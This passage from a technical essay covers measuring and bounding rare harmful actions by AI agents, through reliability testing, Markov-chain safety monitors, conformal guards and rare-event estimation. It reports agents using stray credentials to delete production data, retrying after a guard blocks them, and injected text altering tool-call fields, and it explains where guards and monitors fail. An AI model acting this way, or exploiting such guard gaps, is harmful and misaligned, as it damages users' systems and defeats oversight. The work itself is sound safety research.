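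The odds that the claim is true are therefore 9 to 1 before the test. Each clean run multiplies them by (1 − 0.00001)/(1 − 0.001), or about 1.00099. The odds must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, which takes 755 clean runs instead of the 2,995 needed by counting alone. The firm would need 2,973 runs if its initial confidence were 50%, and 5,191 if it were 10%. At 95% it would need no runs, so the claim would rest entirely on the prior.

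Zhao and colleagues get similar ratios for cars. Someone who is 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver needs 69 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as a human, compared with 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Someone who is 10% confident needs 476 million. Prior evidence strong enough for 90% confidence shortens the test by a factor of four, which is small compared with the factor of a thousand between one row of the table and the next.

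The method has two other drawbacks. It cannot support a claim that the rate is below the engineers' goal, however long the test, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates. It also requires much more testing after a failure. In one of the paper's examples, a single death raises the requirement to 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. This is because the assessor's stated belief includes the possibility that the car almost never kills anyone, and a death is strong evidence against that.

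The 90% also needs evidence to support it. If a development process has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight earlier agents that all met the 0.001% goal, and showing that each one did would take about 300,000 clean runs per agent. Zhao and colleagues suggest a more promising source of evidence, simple safety components that engineers can verify by ordinary means. For an agent, this could be a small program that checks every database command.

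The result also depends on how well the assessor models the test. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the chance of a failure depend on whether the previous execution failed. According to Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, even small departures from independence can matter a great deal. Incomplete logs can also mislead the assessor. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene. If the log records that the monitor failed but not how, even an assessment meant to be cautious can be dangerously optimistic. The same mistake can happen when an agent's log doesn't distinguish deleted tables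 from misfiled notes.

### Using the structure of the system

Knowing how a system is built can also save runs. Butler and Finelli examine an old version of this idea, in which three teams write the same program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence predicts, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. A developer who has a second model review the first one's actions therefore cannot multiply their error rates, and measuring directly how often both fail together saves no runs.

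A newer approach uses the steps within a run. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety monitor for agents that describes each moment by a few yes-or-no facts. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of facts is a state, and the monitor counts how often recorded runs pass from one state to another. In one example, when the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off, the stove was on in the next state in 31 of 184 cases, or 17%. These counts produce a *Markov chain*, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The monitor uses the chain to compute the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, and it warns or stops the agent when that probability is too high.

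In simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, warnings cut unsafe outcomes from 41% to 14%. Stopping the agent cut them to 2.6%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 59% to 10%.

These results are useful for a monitor, but the chain helps less in bounding a rare violation rate. If the tester estimates the chain from complete runs by simple frequencies, the computed probability of ending in an unsafe state equals the share of recorded runs that ended there, which is zero after 3,000 clean runs. ProbGuard can avoid such zeros by adding one imaginary observation to the count for every permitted transition. A state with 184 recorded departures and four permitted successors then has a 0.5% chance of a step that never occurred, but this figure comes from the smoothing rule rather than the agent's behavior.

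An error of ten percentage points is far too large to show a rate of 0.1%, and even that precision can require more than a thousand runs. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that the property their monitor checks requires 185 to 1,016 runs for an error of at most ten points at 95% confidence. The lower figure is the number Hoeffding's inequality requires when a rate is estimated by simple counting. A stronger guarantee that covers many properties at once takes up to about 100,000 runs in the household tasks. The researchers used 30 runs per scenario and do not present their models as certified.

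Treating a side effect as a chain of steps saves runs if the tester can start some of them partway through the chain. Suppose the agent finds a stray token in 2% of runs, tries it in 5% of those cases, and requests a deletion after 1% of those attempts. The overall rate is one in 100,000. With 3,000 runs from each of the three starting points, the tester can bound each probability separately, and the product of the bounds is about 2.3 in 100,000. Reaching the same bound with complete runs would take 130,000 runs with no deletion request.

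The calculation is valid only if "has found a stray token" captures everything relevant about the agent's situation. An agent that came across the token while reading a file may behave differently from one that went looking for it after five refusals. If all the extra runs start from the first situation, the product can be far too low, and adding runs won't correct it. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers sampling error but not a poor choice of states. Littlewood and Strigini had similarly objected that Markov models of ordinary software left out some faults because they assumed that control passes between modules as the designer intended.

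### Before the next model arrives

Anthropic and OpenAI now replace their models every few months, and the count of clean runs restarts with each new model. With 1,000 copies and ten-minute runs, two weeks of testing yields two million runs. If all are clean, the upper bound on the side-effect rate is 1.5 in a million, provided each run uses a different task. Existing task collections are much smaller. If we treat the tasks as independent, a clean result on AppWorld's 750 tasks would give a bound of 0.4%, and one on the 54,000 coding tasks in OpenAI's simulation would give about 0.006%.

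A small firm can therefore do enough testing to show a violation rate of at most 0.1%. A developer that can draw tasks from its own users' work can plausibly show a rate of at most one in 10,000, and perhaps one in 100,000. One in a million is about the lowest rate that testing can show before release, and one in a billion is far too low.

Developers can collect more evidence after release. At ten million runs a day, three million runs take about seven hours, but three billion take 300 days, by which time the model will probably be out of date. Someone also has to check those runs, and any violations affect real users. Releasing the agent in stages limits the damage. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper describes "confidence bootstrapping", a proposal by Bishop and colleagues in which safe operation at one stage justifies the next. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, three million runs without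 a violation give a 95% chance that the next 158,000 will also have none.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how many further test runs a new model needs, given its predecessor's record and the assessor's confidence that the new model is no worse. Suppose the rental firm's old agent passed 755 clean runs, as above. If the firm is certain that the new agent is no worse, it needs no further runs. By their formula, it needs about 205 if it is 99% confident and about 1,930 if it is 80% confident. The last figure exceeds the original 755 because the firm is now relying on this 80% confidence instead of its 90% confidence in the engineers' goal. Near certainty would be hard to justify, given that Mythos 5 did worse than the earlier Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's test of destructive actions.

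IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, yet says that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidelines avoided this problem by requiring plant designers to assume that safety-critical software fails at least once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed, and to rely on separate safety mechanisms for any further reliability. Similarly, a developer who can show that an agent wrongly deletes a database at most once in 10,000 runs, but wants at most one permanent loss in a billion, needs safeguards outside the agent that reduce the risk by a further factor of 100,000 and do not fail when it does.

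## Conformal methods: setting a guard so that the violation rate stays within a budget

A *guard* is a component outside the agent that gives each proposed action a risk score. It executes actions that score at or below a threshold λ, and it blocks the others or passes them to a person. Developers can measure how often a fixed agent does harm by counting runs. With a guard, they can instead choose an acceptable rate of harmful executed actions, the budget α, and look for the largest λ that keeps the rate within that budget.

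Conformal methods find this λ from a *calibration set*, a sample of past actions that a judge has labelled as harmful or harmless. They assume nothing about how the model or the guard works inside.

### Exchangeability and conformal prediction

Conformal methods assume that the data points, including the new one, are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, even though each card limits what the next can be. If harmful actions become more common over time, the next action is not exchangeable with the earlier ones.

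Vladimir Vovk and others began developing conformal prediction in the late 1990s. In its *split* form, one part of the data trains a model, and each example in a separate calibration set gets a score that is high when the correct answer is implausible under the model. If 999 calibration scores and one new score are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 1% chance of being among the ten highest. If the threshold is the 990th smallest calibration score, the new score therefore exceeds it with probability at most 1%.

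*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should consult a person. Suppose the robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model lists possible actions with a probability for each, and the robot keeps those above a calibrated cutoff. If one action remains, the robot carries it out; otherwise it asks the person to choose. Provided the person always chooses correctly, the robot fails only when the correct action falls below the cutoff, and the calibration limits how often that happens.

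This suits tasks where each step has one correct action. A guard against side effects must handle steps with many acceptable actions and a few harmful ones, so it requires a method that can control other kinds of loss.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, supply one. For a guard, let the loss L(λ) of an action be 1 if the action is harmful and the guard would execute it at threshold λ, and 0 otherwise. The method needs two properties of this loss. It has a known maximum B, here 1, and it is monotone, because raising λ can only add executions. Let R(λ) be the average loss over the *n* calibration actions. The developer picks the largest λ for which

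*n*/(*n* + 1) · R(λ) + B/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

and the expected loss on the next action is then at most α.

To see why, suppose the developer also knew the loss of the next action and chose the largest threshold at which the average loss over all *n* + 1 actions is at most α. This choice doesn't depend on the order of the actions. By exchangeability, the next action is therefore equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1, so its expected loss is their average, which is at most α. In practice the developer doesn't know the next loss, so the rule uses its upper bound, B, instead. This makes the chosen threshold at least as strict as the hypothetical one, and a stricter threshold never raises the loss.

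With 999 labelled actions, a budget of 1% and B = 1, the rule becomes (*k* + 1)/1,000 ≤ 0.01, where *k* is the number of harmful actions that the guard would have executed in calibration. The guard may therefore execute at most nine harmful actions, so the developer sets λ just below the tenth-lowest score among the harmful actions.

Even with *k* = 0, the left side is 1/1,000. In general, the rule cannot certify a budget below 1/(*n* + 1). If the developer sets a smaller budget, the guard blocks everything.

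The guard's violation rate will also be close to the budget if the agent proposes enough harmful actions. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(*n* + 1), or 0.8% in the example. In an experiment on finding polyps in medical images, they set a budget of 10% for the share of polyp pixels missed, and the share missed averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data.

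The loss is the share of all *proposed* actions that are executed and cause harm. If a strict guard allows only a tenth of proposed actions to be executed, a budget of 1% permits up to 10% of the executed actions to be harmful.

### The average calibration set and the one at hand

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the expectation averages over calibration sets as well as over next actions. But a developer has only one calibration set. In the example, if no scores are tied and the agent proposes enough harmful actions, 46% of calibration sets lead to a threshold whose true rate of harm is above 1%, and 5% lead to one whose rate is above about 1.6%.

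A stronger guarantee is that the true rate is within the budget for, say, 95% of calibration sets. The risk-controlling prediction sets of Bates and colleagues provide this for monotone losses. The developer computes an upper confidence bound on the rate of harm at each threshold λ, and picks the most permissive threshold for which that bound, and the bound at every stricter threshold, is within the budget α. Checking many thresholds requires no correction, because the true rate only rises with λ, so the choice can go wrong only if the bound fails at the one point where the true rate crosses α.

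*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement that the loss be monotone. The developer lists candidate thresholds in advance and, for each, tests the hypothesis that the true rate exceeds α. To keep the overall chance of a false approval at 5%, the developer can divide the 5% among the candidates, which is the union bound again. Alternatively, each test can use the full 5% if the developer tests the candidates in a fixed order, usually from the strictest to the most permissive, and stops at the first one that fails.

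| Guarantee for a 1% budget | Harmful executions allowed among 999 calibration actions | Fewest calibration actions that can certify 1% |
|---|---|---|
| On average over calibration sets | 9 | 99 |
| For 95% of calibration sets, monotone loss or fixed order | 4 | 299 |
| For 95% of calibration sets, union bound over 100 thresholds | 1 | 757 |

The lower two rows use exact binomial calculations, so they require independent actions. The guarantee that holds for 95% of calibration sets is the better choice for a guard that a firm calibrates once and uses for months, because the firm will keep using the threshold its one sample produced.

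### Safe and useless guards

A guard that blocks every action satisfies any budget. The guarantee also holds if the scores are random numbers, because the proof doesn't depend on their quality. Suppose 5% of an agent's proposed actions are harmful and the budget is 1%. A guard with random scores has to block about 80% of all actions to stay within the budget, while one with perfect scores needs to block only 4%. Both guards have the same guarantee, so a reader also needs to know how much of the agent's work each one allows.

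The labels matter more than the scores, because the calibration controls only the violations that the judge notices.

### A guard for phone agents

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard for agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A 9-billion-parameter model reads the user's goal, the screen and the proposed action, and gives the action a risk score between 0 and 1. Conformal risk control sets the threshold above which the guard blocks an action. A second model examines each blocked action and decides whether to abort, ask the user or tell the agent to reconsider.

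With a 5% budget and 1,075 held-out actions, the calibrated threshold was 0.952. The guard executed 90% of the actions, and 2.42% of all actions were both harmful and executed, well within the budget. But in a separate comparison of designs for the second model, the harm rate at the same threshold was 5.67%, with 93% of actions executed, probably because the second model sent some blocked actions on for execution. The conformal guarantee covers only the guard's own decisions, so a developer who adds a way to bypass the guard has to include it in the calibration.

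Feng and colleagues also tested the system on 150 tasks designed to tempt an agent into harm, such as sharing a document of passwords. Harmful executed actions made up 4.37% of steps, against 3.58% for AutoGLM, an agent without the guard. The guarded system's figure is higher because it executed 80% of steps, while AutoGLM executed only 44%. Among executed steps, 5.3% were harmful with the guard and 6.4% without. The paper calls the share of steps executed the "Goal Achievement Rate", although it doesn't measure whether tasks were completed. The researchers did measure completion on 20 harmless tasks, of which the guarded system finished eight and AutoGLM six, a difference too small to mean much.

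These tasks came from a different source than the calibration data, so the guarantee did not apply to them. The guarantee is doubtful even on the calibration distribution, because the formula treats each step as one data point although steps within an episode are correlated. Feng and colleagues keep all steps of an episode in the same part of the data, which prevents leakage between calibration and testing but does not remove this correlation. Their timing figures imply about five steps per episode, so 1,075 steps would come from only about 200 episodes.

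### Harm that the average hides

A budget for all actions together can leave the dangerous ones almost unprotected. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, show this for the fields of a tool call, such as the recipient, subject and body of an e-mail. A violation here means that untrusted text, for instance from a web page, changed a field against the user's intent and the guard let the new value through. If fields with role *r* make up a share *p*ᵣ of all fields, then an overall budget α guarantees only that the violation rate within that role is at most

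α / *p*ᵣ

Destination fields, such as a recipient or a bank account, made up about 12% of fields in the data. An overall violation budget of 1% therefore allows violations in up to about 8% of them. In one test with a budget of 10%, the overall violation rate was 2.9%, but the guard let through every attacked recipient and account field.

To remedy this, they give each role its own threshold, budget and calibration set. With 145 to 531 recipient and account fields per model, the lowest budget that conformal risk control can certify is between 0.2% and 0.7%, so a 1% budget is feasible. Passwords and other credentials were much rarer. No calibration set had more than 22 of these fields, and the lowest certifiable budget averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with recipients, accounts and commands to certify 1% for the group.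 But the pooled certificate has the original flaw on a smaller scale, since violations could still concentrate in the credentials. Certifying 1% for credentials alone at 95% confidence takes about 300 fields, and all six models together produced only about 91.

With separate budgets, the agents also completed fewer tasks. They completed 35% without any defence, 10% when the guard rejected every call with a flagged field, and 25% when it restored the field to a trusted value instead. The guard interfered with 31% of harmless fields. Whether such losses are acceptable depends on the field. A firm might accept them for payments to new accounts, but probably not for the text of its e-mails.

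The rental firm has the same problem with actions. If 2% of its agent's actions are cancellations and the rest are mostly lookups, the agent could cancel the wrong booking in 5% of cancellations and still stay within a budget of 0.1% for all actions. The firm should therefore calibrate on cancellations alone.

### Blocking changes what comes next

Rahman and colleagues replayed recorded runs, so their agents could not react to being blocked. In live use, a blocked agent will usually try something else. The calibration set includes this behavior only if the guard was already running when the developer collected the data.

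Suppose the firm calibrates on 1,000 actions from unguarded runs, and the chosen threshold would have let nine harmful ones through. In use, the guard blocks 50 of the next 1,000 actions, and the agent tries again after each block. If ten of those new attempts are harmful and score below λ, the guard lets through 19 harmful actions out of 1,050 proposed, or 1.8%, against a budget of 1%. Ten harmful retries is a plausible assumption because, in Anthropic's incidents, models did the most damage after the intended route had failed, and a guard creates such situations when it blocks an action.

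Control engineers have the same difficulty. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) notes that a threshold calibrated under one control policy is not directly valid for the next, because the trajectories have a different distribution. The paper restores a guarantee by adding a margin, which requires a known limit on how much the change of policy can raise the score. Such a limit may be available for a machine with known equations of motion, but nobody has one for a language model responding to a "permission denied" message. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) instead recalibrates repeatedly as decisions change the data, and tests this on loan default prediction.

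*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) constrains the agent's policy itself instead of adding a guard. The method starts with a policy known to be safe and a new one that performs better, and limits the ratio of any action's probability under the deployed policy to its probability under the safe one. Data from the safe policy, reweighted by these ratios, determine how large the limit can be. The approach is promising because developers can compute an agent's action probabilities even when they cannot predict the environment. But the experiments cover medical questions, active learning and the design of molecules, which are easier cases than an agent that takes a hundred dependent actions in a live account.

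### Calibrating on whole runs

A whole run is a better unit than an action because the steps within a run can depend on one another in any way, as long as the runs themselves are exchangeable. The budget then applies to the violation rate per run instead of per action. The drawback is a smaller *n*, since 999 actions may come from only ten runs.

Ren and colleagues did this for their robot by scoring each sequence of steps by the robot's lowest confidence in a correct step. Their calibration sequences assume that every earlier step was correct. In use, this holds until the first error, because a person supplies the right action whenever the robot is unsure. A guard that hands the decision to a competent person therefore meets situations much closer to its calibration data than one that blocks an action and leaves the agent to find another way.

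Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, apply conformal risk control to complete runs of agents that retrieve documents and call tools. Each step *j* gets a risk score S*ⱼ*, and the score of the run is

1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂) ⋯ (1 − Sₜ)

where *t* is the number of steps. One alarming step is enough to make the score high, but so are many mildly suspicious ones. Twenty steps that score 0.05 each give a run a score of 0.64. The guard accepts the run if its score is below the calibrated threshold.

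In the paper's most realistic test, the target was to let failures through in at most 8% of runs, and the second half of the tasks was deliberately harder. A guard that checked only the final answer let failures through in 35.5% of these harder runs. Scoring the whole run with a fixed threshold reduced this to 22.9%, still far above the target because the calibration data no longer matched the tasks. The full method, which also weights calibration runs by their similarity to current ones, reached 5.5%, but it intervened in 86.4% of runs. About 40% of the 13.6% it accepted had failed. More than 90% of the harder runs failed, so the guard still accepted most of the successful ones. The agent was a script with simple tools and no language model, so the test provides little evidence about the agents in use now.

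Accepting or rejecting a complete run works for answers, which a user sees only at the end, but not for side effects such as deleting a table, which happen during the run. Opoku and Banahene include an alarm that can stop a run early, but its guarantee limits false alarms, not missed violations. The firm could instead let the agent work on a copy of the database, score the finished run and apply the changes only if the guard accepts it. The threshold then doesn't affect what the agent does during the run, the loss is monotone, and the guarantee holds exactly if the runs are exchangeable. This seems to be the cleanest use of conformal risk control for agents, but it does not help with e-mails or requests to other companies' servers, which the agent cannot take back.

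### A guarantee that holds at every moment

A firm that runs its agent continuously may want the budget to hold at all times and to apply to the actions that the guard lets through. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) controls the share of released outputs that fail at every point in the stream. The method keeps a separate betting account, like the one described earlier for early stopping, for each of 15 candidate thresholds. Each account bets against the hypothesis that its threshold is unsafe. Once an account has grown enough, the guard treats that threshold as certified, and the guard always uses the most permissive certified threshold. If failures become more common as scores rise and conditions do not drift too much, then with high probability the share of failures stays below α plus a margin that shrinks as the guard releases more outputs.

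In 480 simulated streams of medical, legal, financial and other questions, the share of failures never exceeded the budget. With one budget chosen per subject, between 5% and 25%, the new guard released 53% of answers on average. Ordinary conformal risk control also stayed within budget in all 480 streams, but it released nothing in 26 of 48 settings. In another 16 settings, where the researchers reordered the questions to make conditions change, the new guard again stayed within budget but released nothing in nine. The abstract's claim that it avoids both exceeding the budget and releasing nothing "on every cell" is therefore too strong.

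Checking whether a more permissive threshold would be safe requires knowing whether the outputs that were held back would have failed. An automatic grader can check an answer that no user sees, but for a blocked deletion, someone has to work out what the user would have wanted, or at least try the action on a copy. A violation budget of 5% is also far too lax for deletions.

### Guards that run live

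A stricter guard may even cause more harm if the agent must act on live systems and can react to blocks. Suppose the agent cancels the wrong booking and tries to restore it, but the guard blocks the restoration because it looks unusual. The loss is then no longer monotone, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that conformal risk control can then give an expected loss close to the maximum B, whatever the budget. Two papers extend the guarantee to such losses. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces monotonicity with stability, which roughly means that one more data point hardly changes the outcome of the calibration. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) restricts the choice to a grid of thresholds and requires a calibration set that is large relative to the grid. Both still require data from runs in which the guard was active.

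The simplest solution is to collect such data for each candidate threshold. The firm could pick five thresholds, run the guarded agent at each one on fresh tasks in a realistic copy of its systems, and apply the fixed-order version of Learn then Test, starting with the strictest. With a budget of 1% per run and 95% confidence, each threshold needs 299 runs without a violation, so five need 1,495. The guarantee holds however the agent responds to blocks, because the runs include its responses.

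The firm is then counting violations again, with the guard treated as part of the agent. Weighted and online conformal methods, such as the one in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023), relax exchangeability, but they do not make rare violations easier to measure. Certifying a budget of one in a million takes 999,999 calibration runs in which the guard lets no violations through, even for a guarantee that holds only on average.

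## Estimating violations too rare to observe

A clean test can yield an upper bound without a single observed violation, but measuring the rate itself takes many more runs. In *n* independent runs, the expected number of violations is *np*, and the count typically varies by √(*np*). The relative standard error of the observed rate is therefore

√((1 − *p*)/(*np*)) ≈ 1/√(*np*)

Estimating the violation rate *p* with an error of 10% requires about 100 violations, which means 10⁸ runs if *p* is one in a million. Showing that *p* is at most one in a million would take only three million runs without a violation. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, calculate that estimating a rate of one in a billion with a 10% error takes about 10¹¹ runs.

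Engineers and physicists who simulate rare failures have long used methods that need far fewer runs. Importance sampling makes violations more common in the simulation, then corrects the estimate for that change. Multilevel splitting copies the runs that come closest to a violation. Both can reduce the number of runs by a factor of thousands, but they can produce an estimate that looks precise and is ten times too low.

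### Importance sampling

The rental firm can use importance sampling without changing its agent. In the earlier example, its violation rate is 0.1%, because 1% of requests come from customers with two bookings and the agent errs on 10% of those. If the firm takes half of its test requests from such customers, 5% of the runs contain a violation. These customers are 50 times as common in the test as in real use, so the firm counts each violation as 1/50 of a violation and gets an estimate of 5% / 50 = 0.1%. With 10,000 runs, the relative error falls from 32% to about 4%.

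In general, let P(*y*) be the probability of a complete run *y* in ordinary use, and let Q(*y*) be its probability under the altered distribution, which statisticians call the *proposal*. Dividing and multiplying by Q(*y*) leaves the violation rate unchanged:

*p* = Σ P(*y*) · V(*y*) = Σ Q(*y*) · [P(*y*)/Q(*y*)] · V(*y*)

The last expression is an average over runs from the proposal. The tester draws *n* such runs, gives each violating run the weight *w*(*y*) = P(*y*)/Q(*y*) and each harmless run a weight of zero, and averages the weights. This estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over repeated tests, provided the proposal can produce every violating run that the agent can.

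The ideal proposal draws only violating runs and keeps their relative frequencies:

Q*(*y*) = P(*y*) · V(*y*) / *p*

Every weight then equals *p*, so one run would give the exact answer. Constructing this proposal requires already knowing *p*, but even a rough approximation to it greatly reduces the number of runs needed. Suppose half the runs from some proposal contain a violation, and each violation has a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶. The estimate is 10⁻⁶, and 100 runs give a relative error of 10%, which would take 10⁸ ordinary runs.

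Yang and colleagues split the squared relative error into two parts:

(1/*n*) · [(1 − *r*)/*r* + D/*r*]

Here *r* is the share of the proposal's runs that contain a violation, and D (a chi-square divergence) measures how much the proposal distorts the relative frequencies of violating runs. Keeping D small is harder than increasing *r*, because pushing an agent strongly towards violations tends to favour one way of committing them.

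If violations are rare on every task, changing the mix of tasks is not enough. The tester then has to alter the agent itself, for example by adjusting the model's weights to make violations more likely, and must know the probability of each token under both versions. A developer can get these probabilities, but an outside tester of a commercial model usually can't.

### Weights over long runs

When the agent has been altered, the weight of a run is a product with one factor for every token the model wrote:

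*w*(*y*) = ∏ P(token | everything before it) / Q(token | everything before it)

The responses of files, servers and other people have the same probabilities in P and Q, so these probabilities cancel. The tester doesn't need to know them, an advantage over the tree search of Nazeri and colleagues. However, both versions of the agent must face the same environment. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give this formula for multi-turn conversations with a simulated user, but they did not test it.

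Small differences per token add up quickly. Suppose each factor typically differs from 1 by about 10% in either direction, independently of the others. Treating the logarithms of the factors as normally distributed, the relative variance of the weight after *L* tokens is about

e^(0.01 · *L*) − 1

This is 0.65 for 50 tokens, 22,000 for 1,000 tokens, and about 10⁴³ for 10,000 tokens. At 1,000 tokens the median weight is less than 1% of the average, so a few very large weights determine the estimate, and most tests will not include any of them.

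One remedy is to alter only part of the run. Angell and colleagues let the altered model write the beginning of a response and then switch to the original model, so every later factor in the weight is exactly 1. For an agent, a tester might alter only the choice of command and leave the long reasoning before it unchanged. But if the reasoning has just concluded that deletion is forbidden, the original model would almost never issue a delete command, so the run gets a tiny weight and adds little to the estimate. The runs that matter are those in which the reasoning itself goes wrong, and altering only the command does not make them more common.

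### Multilevel splitting

Splitting uses the unaltered agent. In the earlier example, the agent finds a stray token in 2% of runs, tries it in 5% of those, and requests a deletion in 1% of the runs where it tries the token. A tester could start 1,000 runs, of which about 20 would find a token. The tester saves those 20 situations, including the state of the environment, copies them until there are 1,000 again, and lets the copies continue. About 50 try the token. The tester copies those 50 up to 1,000 in the same way, and about ten request a deletion. The estimated probability of a deletion request is 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁵ per run.

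The relative error is at least 40%, partly because all the later runs descend from only 20 originals. Plain sampling would need about 600,000 complete runs to be as accurate. The copies also start from situations the agent reached, so the tester doesn't have to guess what a typical situation looks like.

Adaptive multilevel splitting sets its levels during the test rather than in advance. A score rates how close each run has come to a violation. At each level, the method keeps the runs with the highest scores, perhaps the top 10%, and replaces the rest with varied copies of those it kept. The estimate is the product of the shares kept at each level, so if each share is 10%, a probability of one in a million takes about six levels. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of samples needed to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁵ at roughly 100,000, compared with ten million for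 plain sampling.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to partly written responses. The method pauses a fixed number of responses at set points, sorts them into bins by score, and gives each bin about the same number of continuations. A bin with 1% of the probability may therefore receive a fifth of the computing, but its responses carry smaller weights to correct for this. The original model writes all the text, so the method avoids the product of token ratios. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any score and that the score's quality affects only the variance.

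A poor score can still remove the advantage over plain sampling. Yang and colleagues tried a related method that copies the partial responses most likely to lead to a chosen word. On ten words with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, it was on average 87% as efficient as plain sampling, because the copies were concentrated on a few high-scoring beginnings.

The perfect score would be the probability that the run will end in a violation, given everything so far. Computing it would require solving the original problem, because before the first token this score equals *p*. Liu and colleagues use the model's internal activations as a substitute. Wang, Dong and colleagues build a score from labelled examples of failures and normal behaviour, so a run scores highly if it resembles failures that someone has already found.

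Some violations have no intermediate stages. When a customer with two bookings mentions "the car for the weekend", the rental firm's agent may pick the wrong booking in a single step. Among earlier runs, only those that involve a customer with two bookings are closer to the mistake than the rest.

### A route that the proposal misses

Suppose an agent can delete a production volume in two ways. In route A, it finds and uses a stray token, with probability 10⁻⁶ per run. In route B, it runs a clean-up script that it wrongly believes is limited to staging, with probability 9 × 10⁻⁶ per run. The violation rate is therefore 10⁻⁵ per run. A tester who has read about PocketOS builds a proposal that makes the agent search for credentials. Under this proposal, half of the runs end in a deletion by route A, each with a weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁶, and no run takes route B.

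After 10,000 runs, the estimate is 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ with a standard error of 0.01 × 10⁻⁶. The true rate is ten times the estimate, or 900 standard errors above it. More runs would shrink the standard error but leave the estimate near 1.00 × 10⁻⁶.

The estimate is biased if the proposal can never take route B. But language models give almost every continuation some probability, so suppose that route B has a probability of 10⁻⁹ under the proposal. The estimate is then unbiased, meaning that it is correct when averaged over all possible tests, but almost every test gives an estimate ten times too low. A test of 10,000 runs has a one in 100,000 chance of including a run by route B, and that run's weight of 9,000 would raise the estimate to 0.9, or a violation in 90% of runs.

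Standard diagnostics don't reveal the problem. The *effective sample size* in importance sampling is the number of equally weighted runs that would give the same precision. It is high here because all the observed weights are similar. Yang and colleagues warn that it can stay high no matter how badly the proposal distribution undersamples violations that no run has found.

Yang and colleagues also observed a comparable failure in the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026), which biases sampling towards high scores by repeatedly rewriting the ends of responses. They applied it to five words, and it estimated the probabilities of the two most common ones reasonably well. For the other three, which had probabilities below 10⁻⁵, it never produced the word and returned an estimate of zero. The chains of rewrites can pass the usual convergence check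 even in such cases.

Mixing in an equal number of runs from the unaltered agent keeps every weight at or below 2, so the absurd estimate of 90% can't occur. But a mixed sample of 10,000 runs has only about a 4% chance of including route B. Angell and colleagues instead mix the two models at every token. This keeps every ratio finite, but with equal shares the weight of a 50-token response is only guaranteed not to exceed 2⁵⁰.

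Aiming the proposal at a step that all routes share helps more. Both routes end in a request to delete the volume, so a proposal that favours such requests could cover both. Yang and colleagues recommend this approach because harmless runs that reach the shared step only waste samples, whereas violations that avoid it are missed. In a preliminary test, they trained a proposal to produce the word "connect" and used it for related events. The error grew both when they widened the event to include other words and when they required extra words. The tester still has to know what the routes have in common, and a proposal based on deletion requests would miss an agent that overwrites the volume with an empty one.

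### Lower bounds and upper bounds

An estimate that may have missed a route still gives a lower bound on *p*. By *Markov's inequality*, a quantity that is never negative exceeds 20 times its average at most 5% of the time. The estimate is never negative and its average is *p*, so with 95% confidence *p* is at least a twentieth of the estimate. In the example this gives 5 × 10⁻⁸, a correct lower bound even though the estimate is wrong. The bound also holds if the proposal can't take route B, since a missing route only lowers the estimate's average.

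Splitting the 10,000 runs into ten independent batches gives a much tighter lower bound than dividing by 20. The chance that all ten estimates exceed 1.35*p* is at most 1/1.35¹⁰, or about 5%. The smallest estimate divided by 1.35 is therefore a lower bound on *p* with 95% confidence, here about 7 × 10⁻⁷.

Wang, Dong and colleagues use Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's to every stage of a process at once, to prove a similar result for splitting. The tester can stop at any level and still limit how far the estimate exceeds the true probability, provided the estimate at each level is not too high on average. This limit, which they describe as an upper envelope on the estimate, restricts only overestimation, so it gives only a lower bound on the true probability.

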